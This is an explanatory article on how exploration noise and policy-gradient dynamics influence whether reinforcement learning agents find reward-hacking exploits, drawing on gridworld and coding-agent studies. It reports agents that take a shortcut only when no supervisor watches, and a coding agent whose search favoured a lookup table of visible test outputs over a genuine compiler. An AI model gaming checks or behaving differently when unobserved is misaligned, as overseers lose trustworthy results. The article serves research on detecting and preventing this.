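# Exploration noise and reward-hacking local optima in reinforcement learning

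## Reward hacking, local optima and exploration noise

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error, without being shown the right action. It observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by more reward become more frequent. Exploration noise is randomness that a designer adds to the agent's actions or internal parameters so that the agent tries behaviour it does not currently prefer. How much noise to use is an old engineering question, but it also matters for safety, because the reward usually only approximates what the designer wants and the noise affects which way of scoring well the agent finds.

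A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in situation s. The return is the sum of the rewards along one run, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, three rewards of 1 give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The value of a policy, J(π), is its average return.

### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the reward the agent trains on. The true reward, which the agent never receives, scores what the designer wants. In most applications nobody can write the true reward down, but in a toy problem the experimenter can. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) introduced a set of small grid environments, each with an observed reward and a hidden "performance function", which deliberately differ in some of them. An exploit is a behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward but badly on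 the true reward, and reward hacking is training or behaviour that gains proxy reward through an exploit. The standard example is a boat in a racing game that circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

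J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If the first function is the proxy, moving from π to π′ increases proxy reward and decreases true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two functions are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 in true reward. A proxy that gives 1 for only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 in true reward, while cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 in true reward. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot can't partly clean a room.

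The second proxy is harmless when the robot acts deterministically, but a little randomness makes it hackable. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten, for a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. The first policy has the higher proxy reward but the lower true reward.

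That is an instance of the main theorem. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant, meaning that every policy earns the same from it. (The paper's abstract gives only the constant case.) A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later visits discounted. Its value is the sum of those counts, each multiplied by its reward, so a reward function amounts to a direction in the space of counts. Stochastic policies fill a solid region of that space, so unless the two directions coincide, some small step inside the region raises the policy's value under one reward function and lowers it under the other. With a finite set of policies, such a step may not lead to another policy in the set, which is why every finite set with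 at least two distinguishable policies admits some non-trivial unhackable pair of reward functions.

Keeping the noise small doesn't help, because the theorem also covers the set of nearly deterministic policies, which favour one action in each situation and explore with some probability. It also covers the set of policies that come close to the best proxy score.

The theorem establishes that exploits exist for nearly every proxy, but not that a given training run will find one. The definition counts any reversal, however slight, between any two policies, however unlikely training is to visit them. Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about the path that training takes, and they note that a hackable proxy is far from a guarantee of hacking. Exploration noise can affect whether a run finds an exploit.

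### Two peaks

In a simplified picture, all possible policies lie along a line, and height shows each policy's average proxy reward. The exploit is a tall, narrow peak, and the intended behaviour is a lower, broad hill some distance away. An agent that improves by small steps walks uphill from its starting point. If it starts on the slope of the hill, it stops at the hilltop, which is a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves, although a distant policy may score higher.

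Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that policy gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, but this guarantee doesn't extend to the best optimum, which can be far better. Skalse and colleagues report that researchers had studied Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, for years before an agent discovered cartwheeling, which beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

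Most of the literature treats getting stuck on the lower peak as a failure and exploration as the remedy. In the two-peak picture, however, the designer wants the agent to stay on the lower peak, and a better search finds the exploit on the higher one. So there is reason to doubt that more exploration helps, even before any experiment.

But noise can also make the narrow peak less attractive. Suppose the peak is 10 high and 0.2 wide, the hill is 6 high and 4 wide, both have flat tops, and the reward is zero everywhere else. If noise makes the agent's position vary uniformly over an interval 2 wide, an agent centred on the peak collects 10 × 0.2/2 = 1 on average, while one centred on the hill still collects 6.

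The argument assumes that the exploit is narrow, which needs testing. An exploit can just as well be a broad region that almost any clumsy behaviour falls into, while the intended behaviour is narrow and takes precision to maintain. In that case, the same jitter favours the exploit. Experiments with parameter noise give evidence about which case is common. The line is also a simplification, because a network with millions of parameters can move in millions of directions, and a dead end along one may have a way round along another.

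### How the agent learns from what it samples

An agent gets a reward only for the action it took. Suppose one action gives an average reward of 1 and another gives an average of 2, but the first trial of the better action happens to give 0. An agent that tries each action once and then always takes the one with the highest estimated reward will never return to the better action and correct its estimate. For the same reason, it won't learn to use an exploit it has never tried.

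Epsilon-greedy is the simplest remedy. The agent takes a uniformly random action with probability ε, and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the lower-rated action with probability 0.1/2 = 0.05 and the higher-rated one with probability 0.95.

The softmax policy (also called Boltzmann exploration) makes the probabilities depend on the ratings r(s,a):

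π(a|s) = exp(r(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(r(s,b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The number τ is the temperature; a high value brings the probabilities close to equal, and a value near zero gives nearly always the best-rated action. With ratings of 4 and 6 and τ = 1, the worse action gets 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12. Murphy sets the two rules side by side, and some of his figures show the difference:

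| Ratings of the two actions | Chance of the worse action, epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1) | Chance of the worse action, softmax (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Epsilon-greedy exploration tries an action with a very low estimated value as often as one whose estimate is nearly the highest. Softmax exploration mostly tries actions whose estimates are close to the highest, and almost never tries one with a very low estimate, even if that estimate is wrong.

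Both rules turn ratings into actions. A policy gradient method skips the ratings and adjusts the policy's parameters θ directly. After the agent takes action a and collects return G, the update is

θ ← θ + η (G − b) ∇ log π(a|s),

where η is the step size, ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable, and b is the baseline, typically an estimate of the return the agent usually gets from that situation. A return of 3 against a baseline of 2 gives a factor of +1 and the action becomes more likely; a return of 1 gives −1 and it becomes less likely. The baseline changes nothing on average, because the action probabilities always sum to one, but a well-chosen one makes the updates much less erratic.

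In the simplest version, the policy is a softmax over one adjustable preference per action, and the baseline is the average reward. The average gradient for an action's preference is then the action's probability times its margin over the baseline. An exploit that beats the baseline by 8 but has probability 0.001 gets a gradient of 0.008. An ordinary good action that beats it by 1 and has probability 0.3 gets a gradient of 0.3, which is nearly forty times as large, so training mostly reinforces good actions that the policy already takes often.

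Left alone, this process tends to concentrate probability on a few actions, and an action with almost no probability gives the agent almost nothing to learn from. The entropy of a policy measures how far it is from that state:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

With an entropy bonus, training maximises reward plus τH, where H is the policy's entropy and τ is the weight of the bonus. *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016) traces this bonus to Williams and Peng in 1991. It is usually used to keep a policy from becoming deterministic too early. Using natural logarithms, two equally likely actions have an entropy of log 2 = 0.69, and a 95-to-5 split has 0.20. If one action gives a reward of 1 and the other 0.9, always taking the first scores 1. Splitting evenly averages 0.95 in reward, and with τ = 0.1 the bonus raises this to 0.95 + 0.069 = 1.019, so the random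 policy scores higher. With τ = 0.01 the random policy scores only 0.957, which is less than 1.

The entropy of a policy over n actions is at most log n, so in a one-step problem the policy that maximizes reward plus the entropy bonus gives up at most τ log n in reward, or 0.14 for four actions at τ = 0.1. The bonus does not generally make the reward landscape concave. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), that would take an unreasonably large τ.

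Language models bring one more variant. Group Relative Policy Optimization, GRPO, is a policy gradient method that the DeepSeekMath paper introduced, and it takes its baseline from the model's other attempts at the same task. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage, the factor that multiplies its update, is, as *DAPO* (2025) writes it,

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

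If one of four answers earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. *OR Else* (2026) describes the advantage estimate as dependent on group size and the diversity of the rewards.

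The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages larger when nearly all the answers in a group earn the same reward. A lone success has an advantage of 3.87 in a group of sixteen, compared with 1.73 in a group of four. The advantage is the same whether that success is a correct solution or an exploit.

### Noise while collecting data, and noise that stays

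Exploration noise can serve only to gather data, or it can be part of the policy that training optimises. Several results that look contradictory differ in which of these roles the noise plays.

Q-learning is the clearest example of an algorithm that uses noise only to collect data. It learns a rating for every action in every situation, and it computes those ratings as if the agent will act greedily from the next step on, regardless of the random actions that produced the data. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next, including any noise. Suppose the next situation offers a safe action rated 10 and a disastrous one rated −10, and the agent acts epsilon-greedily with ε = 0.2. Q-learning values that situation at 10. Sarsa values it, on average, at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so it learns to avoid situations where a random action could do serious damage.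 Leike and colleagues make the same distinction when discussing agents that humans can interrupt. They note that what Q-learning learns does not depend on the policy that collected the data, while what Sarsa and policy gradient methods learn does.

An entropy bonus with weight τ makes randomness part of the objective, so the optimal policy is random whenever τ is above zero. In a one-step problem, that policy is the softmax policy with temperature τ, but over many steps the two differ. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) classes softmax exploration as a heuristic for choosing actions, which does not optimise reward plus entropy.

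In the two-peak picture, collection noise changes which parts of the line the agent visits but not the heights. Noise inside the optimised policy does change the heights, and it cut the narrow peak from 10 to 1. Switching that noise off after training returns the peak to 10, but by then the agent may have settled far from it.

Language-model work often measures training rewards with a random policy and test scores with a deterministic one. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trained with GRPO on randomly sampled groups of answers, then tested with greedy decoding, in which the model always emits its most probable next token. A run that looks safe under one policy can behave differently under the other, so anyone judging it needs to know which policy produced the results.

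Setting up a run involves several decisions, roughly in this order. The first step is to work out what kind of optimum the exploit is, since that determines whether better search moves the agent towards the exploit or away from it. The second is to consider what the untrained policy will sample in its first episodes, because the first updates act on those samples. It then makes sense to pick ε and its schedule, or the weight of the entropy bonus, and to choose between noise in the actions and noise in the parameters. If the policy has already settled in the wrong optimum, the problem becomes how to move it. Several of these answers are different for a language model, because pretraining gives it strong tendencies before it receives any reward.

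## Is the exploit a local or a global optimum of the reward?

In a simple model, a training run ends on either the intended behaviour or an exploit. If the run explores very little, its result depends on where it starts, and it settles on the exploit with some probability s. If it explores enough to measure both behaviours accurately, it settles on the one that earns more proxy reward. When that is the exploit, the run always ends in reward hacking, so the extra exploration raises the risk by 1 − s. When it is the intended behaviour, the run never ends in reward hacking, so the extra exploration lowers the risk by s. Whether the risk rises or falls therefore depends only on which behaviour earns more, and s affects only the size of the change.

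An exploit that earns more proxy reward than any other policy is a global optimum. One that earns less than the intended behaviour can still trap an agent, but only as a local optimum. Ties are possible too, and some runs look like reward hacking although the reward is correct. That makes four cases:

| Case | Where thorough exploration ends | Effect of more exploration | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
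| The exploit earns less than the intended behaviour | Intended behaviour | Helps | Absent Supervisor, with the shortcut in every episode |
| The two earn the same | Either one | The agent gains nothing by leaving the exploit | Boat Race |
| The exploit earns the most | Exploit | Finds the exploit sooner | Absent Supervisor, with the shortcut only when nobody watches |
| The reward is correct, but the agent is stuck on a poor policy | Intended behaviour | Helps, and this is not reward hacking | Island Navigation |

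The examples are gridworlds by Leike and colleagues, which are small enough to check by hand. The agent moves one cell at a time and gets a reward of -1 per step. In gridworlds with a goal cell, entering it gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode. Episodes last at most 100 steps.

### Absent Supervisor

In this gridworld the short route to the goal crosses a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can observe whether the supervisor is there. Stepping on the tile lowers the agent's reward by 30 only if the supervisor is present, while the true reward subtracts 30 in both cases. Leike and colleagues compare the problem to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

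Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, ran language-model agents on several of these gridworlds and gives the returns for both routes. The unpunished shortcut earns 47, which fits a route of three steps (50 − 3), and the nine-step detour earns 41. With the punishment, the shortcut earns 17. A policy has to cover both kinds of episode, so the relevant figures are averages over the two:

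| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in every episode | (47 + 17)/2 = 32 | 17 |
| Detour in every episode | 41 | 41 |
| Shortcut only when the supervisor is absent | (47 + 41)/2 = 44 | (17 + 41)/2 = 29 |

Suppose an agent starts by always taking the shortcut. With more exploration, it learns that the detour earns more reward on average, and its true reward rises from 17 to 41. With still more exploration, it learns to save six steps by taking the shortcut when nobody is watching. Its proxy reward rises again, from 41 to 44, but its true reward drops to 29. Exploration first helped and then did harm under the same reward function, because the first exploit earns less proxy reward than the intended behaviour and the second earns more.

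Whether the safe policy is a local optimum depends on what the agent can change in one small step. If it can change its behaviour in the unsupervised episodes alone, taking the shortcut there with probability p earns 41 + 3p on average. This increases with p, so the safe policy is not a local optimum. If the agent's network treats both kinds of episode alike, the same p applies to both and the average is 41 − 9p, which decreases with p. The safe policy is then a local optimum, but only while the agent doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of episode. The agent can therefore leave the safe policy without more exploration noise if it learns to tell them apart from its observations.

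Leike and colleagues trained two agents, A2C (a policy gradient method) and Rainbow (a descendant of Q-learning), on each gridworld for a million steps. Both agents learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. Rainbow started with entirely random actions and became less random as training went on, so a lack of exploration can't explain its failure. If anything, exploration let it learn the difference between episodes with and without the supervisor.

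Leike and colleagues ran 20 random seeds per agent and discarded the worst-performing quarter because A2C was unstable. If "worst-performing" meant lowest in observed reward, this would tend to remove runs that never found the exploit. The results are good evidence that both agents can find the exploit, but weaker evidence about how often they do.

### Boat Race

Boat Race is a simplified gridworld version of CoastRunners, the game with the circling boat. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* explains that CoastRunners does not directly reward progress around the course. In Boat Race, the agent gets a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and the designer wants it to drive clockwise laps.

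A lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrow tiles, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4, or 0.5 per step. An agent can also step onto one arrow tile, step back off and repeat, which earns 3 − 2 = 1 every two steps, also 0.5 per step. Both policies earn 50 over a 100-step episode, although the agent that laps completes 12.5 laps and the one that steps back and forth completes none.

Neither discounting nor random actions break the tie. Arrow tiles alternate with plain ones, so both policies receive the same sequence of rewards, +2, −1, +2, −1, and discounting affects them equally. Random actions don't favour either policy because, from an arrow tile, a step forwards and a step backwards both lead to a corner with an arrow tile ahead. The four sides of the track are identical, so the expected future reward is the same from either corner, even with noise. With a small entropy bonus, the best policy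 therefore goes forwards and backwards equally often from each arrow tile. On average that agent laps at half the intended speed, which is better than going back and forth without lapping but doesn't solve the problem.

Both A2C and Rainbow learned to dither. Laps give exactly the same reward, so a difference in reward can't be the reason. A plausible reason is that dithering requires the right move on only two tiles, while a lap requires it on eight, so an agent is likely to learn dithering first. After that, changing its behavior would not increase its reward.

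A designer can break the tie by changing the reward. If stepping backwards off an arrow tile subtracted 3 from the reward, laps would still earn 0.5 per step, but dithering would earn (3 − 3 − 2)/2 = −1. Extra exploration would then favour the laps. Leike and colleagues point to the same flaw, noting that the reward is not "potential shaped". A potential-shaped reward equals the change in a fixed score of the agent's position, so going back loses whatever going forward earned. Such a reward would not be enough by itself, because a complete lap also ends where it began and would earn nothing from it.

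Knowing the environment isn't enough to tell whether an exploit is a local or a global optimum. Gallego also uses Boat Race, and his figures for clockwise driving, a visible return of 10 and a hidden return of 20, are consistent with 20 steps at a visible reward of 0.5 each. But the behaviour he calls hacking is driving counter-clockwise, which has a visible return of −5. An agent that does this can gain a lot of visible return by exploring, whereas one that steps back and forth on an arrow tile cannot.

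### Island Navigation

Here a robot has to cross an island to a goal without entering the water, which would break it and end the episode. The agent trains on the true reward, so there is no misspecified reward to exploit. The same is true of two other environments by Leike and colleagues, "Whisky and Gold" and "Friend or Foe".

The robot can still learn to drown early, which looks perverse. Drowning on its second step scores −2, while wandering for the full 100 steps without finding the goal scores −100. The paper describes no penalty for the water beyond the end of the episode, but even an extra penalty of 50 would not reverse this order, because the early drowning would score −52.

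Suppose a robot that stays out of the water reaches the goal with probability q, after 30 steps on average, and otherwise wanders until time runs out. Its average return is 20q − 100(1 − q), or 120q − 100. That beats the −2 from drowning immediately only if q is above 0.82. Even with the extra penalty for drowning, q would have to be above 0.4. An untrained robot may reach the goal far less often, in which case drowning immediately gives a higher return until the robot improves a great deal. But if it learned to reach the goal in ten steps, it would score 40, so drowning is a local optimum and far from the best policy.

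A robot that walks straight into the sea is not reward hacking, because drowning also scores badly on the true reward. Turning exploration down in response would be a mistake, since the robot needs more experience of reaching the goal. Both A2C and Rainbow eventually learned the task. There is a separate reason to be careful with random actions, because Leike and colleagues want the robot to stay out of the water during training as well as after it.

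### What happens when search goes on for longer

These sums give the result of thorough exploration, but real runs stop long before that point. Some of the most direct evidence on what happens before then comes from coding agents. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

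Each agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check a single feature. A held-out set, which the agent never sees, combines the same features. In the database task, for example, visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test may need both in one query. The held-out tests add no requirements beyond the specification, and a reference program passes every test in both sets. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the gap

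Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

This experiment does not train a model. An outer loop prompts the agent for a new version of the program, runs the visible tests and selects which version to build on. More steps produce more candidates, so the experiment tests the effect of more search, but it has no epsilon or entropy bonus to vary.

Longer search did not remove the gap. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the average gap over the middle half of runs stayed above zero at every step. For two of the agents, Codex and Claude Code, it started fairly small and rose clearly later in the search. The 90th percentile, a measure of how bad the worst runs were, remained high throughout and often increased. However, the average gap stayed fairly flat with Autoresearch, an outer loop that refines a single chain of programs and keeps the best version so far. Which outer loop gave the largest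 gap depended on the agent.

An earlier study by the same team covered 43 tasks in which agents had to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation on graphics chips. The proxy was the speed of the kernel on its own, and the real measure was how fast a whole model trained with the new kernel in place. Across all tasks, the gap between the success rates on the proxy and the real measure grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

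One run on the C compiler task shows how search can make things worse. The agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version only looked up outputs in a 2,900-line table, which the agent had made by running the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The outer loop, a tree search called AIDE, selected it over the genuine compiler.

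The lookup table is only a local optimum, because the reference compiler passes 100% of the visible tests, and a sufficiently thorough search would abandon the table. But the table scored 44 points higher than the genuine compiler that the run had actually produced. For an agent with limited exploration, the exploit should be compared with the best version of the intended behaviour that the agent can reach, which may be much worse than the best version that exists. Thorough exploration reduces hacking in the long run, but more search can increase it for a long time first if the exploit is easier to reach.

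On the database task, one program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, so it tied with the reference program for the highest possible visible score. As in Boat Race, the way out is to change the proxy. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and held-out scores on this task fell from 35 points to 9. But a better proxy doesn't help much if the agent can't yet do what it rewards. On the C compiler task, richer tests increased the gap by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy more tests on tightly connected code.

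The gap measures more than cheating. A program that handles each feature separately but fails on combinations may be unfinished, and Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare when they sorted the programs into categories. A kernel that runs faster alone but doesn't speed up training may also be a genuine attempt at optimization that didn't help. So the evidence that longer search makes the visible score less trustworthy is stronger than the evidence that it makes agents look for loopholes.

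The worry that better optimisation leads to more reward hacking predates coding agents. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote proxy rewards by hand for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. Pan and colleagues varied model size, action resolution, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than less capable ones.

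In some of Pan and colleagues' experiments, the agent suddenly switched to a qualitatively different behaviour once its capability passed a threshold, and the true reward dropped sharply. This is what one would expect if the agent had crossed from the hill to the narrow peak, and it is a problem for anyone who plans to increase exploration gradually and stop at the first sign of trouble. However, the experiments did not vary exploration noise, so they support the general claim about stronger optimisation but leave open how much noise can contribute.

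The coding results show the opposite trend with capability. Stronger models had smaller gaps, although every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The two findings could both hold if the effect of capability depends on whether the exploit earns more reward than the intended behaviour. In the coding tasks, no program can score higher than the reference on the visible tests, so a more capable agent can get full marks by solving the task as intended. In the experiments of Pan and colleagues, the more capable agents found policies that earned more proxy reward but less true reward. Neither paper tests this explanation, but there is little reason to expect capability, or exploration, to have the same effect in both settings.

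### Scoring the two behaviours before training

A designer can often find out which case applies without training anything. The designer writes the intended policy and the known exploit by hand, or records a person carrying them out, then runs both in the training environment and compares their average proxy reward. If the exploit scores higher but the designer judges it plainly worse, the two policies are an example of the reversal that Skalse and colleagues use to define a hackable reward.

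The comparison has to use the return that the algorithm actually maximises. Suppose an exploit gives a reward of 1 on every step of a 100-step episode, while the intended behaviour gives a reward of 150 only on the last step. Without discounting, the intended behaviour has the higher return, 150 to 100. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return falls to 150 × 0.99⁹⁹ = 55, while the exploit's is 63. A designer who compared undiscounted returns would conclude that exploration was safe, even though the exploit scores higher on the agent's objective. For the same reason, if the training method optimises the noisy policy, both behaviours should be evaluated with the noise switched on.

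It also takes enough episodes to cover the conditions that matter. In Absent Supervisor, a designer who ran three episodes would have a one-in-eight chance of the supervisor being present in all of them. An agent that cheats only when unobserved would then take the detour and score 41 points each time, so it would be indistinguishable from the safe policy.

A win for the intended policy is more informative than a loss. A hand-written policy is rarely the best version of the intended behaviour, so if it outscores the exploit, a polished one would too. If it loses, either the reward or the demonstration may be at fault, and it's worth improving the demonstration before rewriting the reward. The designer should put the same effort into the exploit, because an agent may find a better version than the one the designer sketched. If the agent has made a competent, honest attempt of its own, the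 designer should score that as well. In the compiler example, the three scores would be 100 for the reference, 97 for the lookup table and 53 for the agent's own compiler. The proxy ranks the right program highest, but an agent at 53 is much more likely to find the lookup table first.

If the exploit earns more reward than a good demonstration, turning exploration down only delays the exploit, and the designer should fix the reward. If the two earn the same, a small change to the reward can make the intended behaviour strictly better. If the intended behaviour earns clearly more and the agent can reach it, more exploration is sensible, at least as far as the listed exploit is concerned. The test can't cover exploits that nobody has thought of. In Absent Supervisor, a designer who had imagined only an agent that always takes the shortcut would measure 32 for the exploit and 41 for the intended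 behaviour, and would turn exploration up. The agent could then find another exploit that earns 44.

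## Which behaviour the policy samples first

By comparing rewards, a designer can predict which behaviour a policy would settle on after thorough exploration. A real run may stop much earlier, and what it has learned by then depends heavily on what the policy sampled at the start. Policy gradient updates favour actions that are already common, so a behaviour learned early can prevent the policy from learning a higher-reward one that it rarely tries. This can keep a run from learning an exploit or keep it stuck in one.

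### How a common action outgrows a better one

Take one situation with several actions and a softmax policy with one adjustable score θ per action, so that π(a) is proportional to exp(θ_a). Raising θ_a by a tiny amount δ raises π(a) by δπ(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers the probability of every other action b by δπ(a)π(b). The average reward J = Σ π(b) r(b) therefore changes by δ times

π(a) r(a) − π(a) Σ π(b) r(b) = π(a) (r(a) − J).

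Gradient ascent moves each score in proportion to that quantity:

change in θ_a = η π(a) (r(a) − J).

The bracket is the action's advantage, so each score moves by the action's probability times its advantage. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the same formula for problems with many situations, with an extra factor for how often the policy visits each one. The policy is therefore slow to learn an exploit that starts in a rarely visited situation, because it seldom gets there and seldom takes the action that begins the exploit when it does.

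The difference between two actions' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If a mediocre action's score grows faster than a better action's, the mediocre action becomes more probable relative to the better one and starts the next update with a larger lead. Rewards often lie in a narrow range, such as 0 to 1, while probabilities can differ by a factor of a thousand, so early in training differences in probability usually matter more than differences in reward.

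*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives a three-action example of how starting probabilities affect training. When the best action starts at 5%, a worse one at 1% and the third at 94%, the policy gets close to the optimum within 100 updates. When the best action starts at 1% and the worse one at 5%, the policy first moves towards the worse action, and the probability of the best action falls before it recovers.

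Learning can still be slow when every action starts with the same probability. The same paper proves that, from this uniform start, the policy's average reward is within 5K²/t of the best possible after t updates, where K is the number of actions. By this bound, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 takes 900 updates with three actions and a million with a hundred. These are upper limits, and many problems need fewer updates. But *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) constructs a problem where gradient ascent stays in a poor region for a number of updates proportional to the number of actions.

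### Faithful work against a hack

Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects what it learns during training, applied this formula to reward hacking in a July 2026 post on LessWrong. The toy policy in the post has three behaviours. Failing receives a reward of 0. Faithful work receives 0.8 on average because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks. The hack always works and receives 1.0.

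Suppose the policy starts with 9% faithful work and 1% hacking. The average reward is 0.09 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.082, and the first updates (with η = 1) are:

| Behaviour | Probability | Reward | Advantage | First update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.90 | 0 | −0.082 | −0.074 |
| Faithful work | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.718 | 0.065 |
| Hack | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.918 | 0.009 |

The policy learns faithful work first because it samples faithful work nine times as often as the hack. The hack has the larger advantage, but the update towards faithful work is still seven times as large.

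That doesn't last, because an advantage is relative to the current average reward. Once failures have almost disappeared, the policy samples faithful work with probability f and the hack with probability h, so the average reward is 0.8f + h. The hack's advantage is then 0.2f and that of faithful work is −0.2h. Every further update raises the hack's score by 0.2fh and lowers the score of faithful work by the same amount, however rare the hack is.

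When the calculation is continued numerically from the same start, faithful work passes 50% after about nine updates. The hack's share peaks at about 2%, falls to about 0.3%, then rises slowly, overtaking faithful work only after roughly 2,000 updates. Someone who stopped the run at update 500 would have seen the hack's share fall for nearly the whole run and might conclude that training was removing it.

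Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that, in softmax mixtures under continuous gradient ascent, every behaviour that earns less than the maximum eventually vanishes. In this model, a good initial policy can therefore delay the exploit that earns the most from taking over, but can't prevent it.

If two behaviours both earn the maximum reward, their advantages are always equal, so the one that starts out more common always gets the larger update. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that the ratio between their probabilities keeps growing throughout training. The starting probabilities therefore determine which behaviour the policy favours, so designers gain the most from controlling what the policy samples first when behaviours are tied.

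Different ways of thinking may often earn the same reward, since a reward that scores only the result doesn't depend on the reason for producing it. Geodesic models this with an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking that earn the same reward in training. Policies that started with different mixtures of the two had identical training curves, but only the one that started mostly aligned generalised well beyond the training tasks.

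Barzdukas and colleagues tried something similar with a language model. They fine-tuned Google's small Gemma 3 1B model on 1,500 transcripts to answer as one of two characters with equal probability. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. They then ran reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the underlying questions were the same. Training had reweighted two behaviours that the model already had. This is evidence that such selection can happen in a language model, but because the experimenters planted both behaviours, it doesn't show how often ordinary training works that way.

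### Small batches and large steps

The formula above uses exact averages, but a real update uses a finite group of samples. Geodesic's simulations replace a behaviour's probability with the share of the group that shows it, and J with the group's mean reward. Up to a constant factor, this is GRPO with one update per batch and no division by the standard deviation.

About 92% of groups of eight samples from the starting policy above contain no hack (0.99⁸ = 0.92), so the hack usually gets no update. But about 4% contain exactly one hack and seven failures. The group's mean reward is then 0.125, and the hack's score moves by η × (1/8) × (1 − 0.125) = 0.109η, twelve times the exact update. With η = 1, the hack's probability rises from 1% to 1.2%, which hardly matters. With η = 10, it rises to 7%. The probability of faithful work also rises, from 9% to 21%, because the same update makes failure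 less likely. But faithful work is then only three times as common as the hack, down from nine times, and the next groups are much more likely to contain hacks.

Geodesic found the same pattern. With two equally good behaviours and a symmetrical start, some runs ended with one and some with the other. The spread was much wider with small batches, large steps and few updates. When the hack was available, some runs learned to hack even from starting points where the exact calculation led to faithful work, because they happened to sample the hack early.

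When a training recipe uses small groups and a high learning rate, one run without reward hacking is weak evidence that the recipe is safe, so the designer should repeat it with several random seeds. Larger groups and a lower learning rate make the runs more alike by keeping each one closer to the average path, but that only helps if the average path leads to the intended behaviour within the planned number of updates.

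Geodesic states that these toy models don't prove that the same effects occur in large language models. The toy setup has one task, three behaviours and an independent score for each. In a neural network the behaviours share parameters, so reinforcing one can also raise or lower the scores of the others. Geodesic also leaves open whether parameterising the policy differently would change the results, including whether it could make a run settle permanently on a worse solution.

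### The chance of meeting a rare exploit

If each rollout (one complete attempt at a task) contains the exploit with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of meeting it at least once in n rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1%, the chance of sampling the exploit at least once is about 6% in 64 rollouts, about 50% in 690, and over 99% in 6,400. These figures assume that p stays constant, but training changes it. If ordinary solutions become dominant within the first few hundred rollouts, p may fall before the policy samples the exploit. It may also rise if the exploit resembles something that training reinforces.

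Exploration noise changes p, and how much depends on the length of the exploit. Suppose there are four actions and the agent prefers a different action at every step where the exploit needs a particular one. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, it then takes the required action with probability ε/4, and the probabilities multiply:

| Exact steps the exploit needs | Chance per attempt, ε = 0.1 | Chance per attempt, fully random (ε = 1) |
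|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.000016 | 0.016 |
| 10 | about 10⁻¹⁶ | about 10⁻⁶ |

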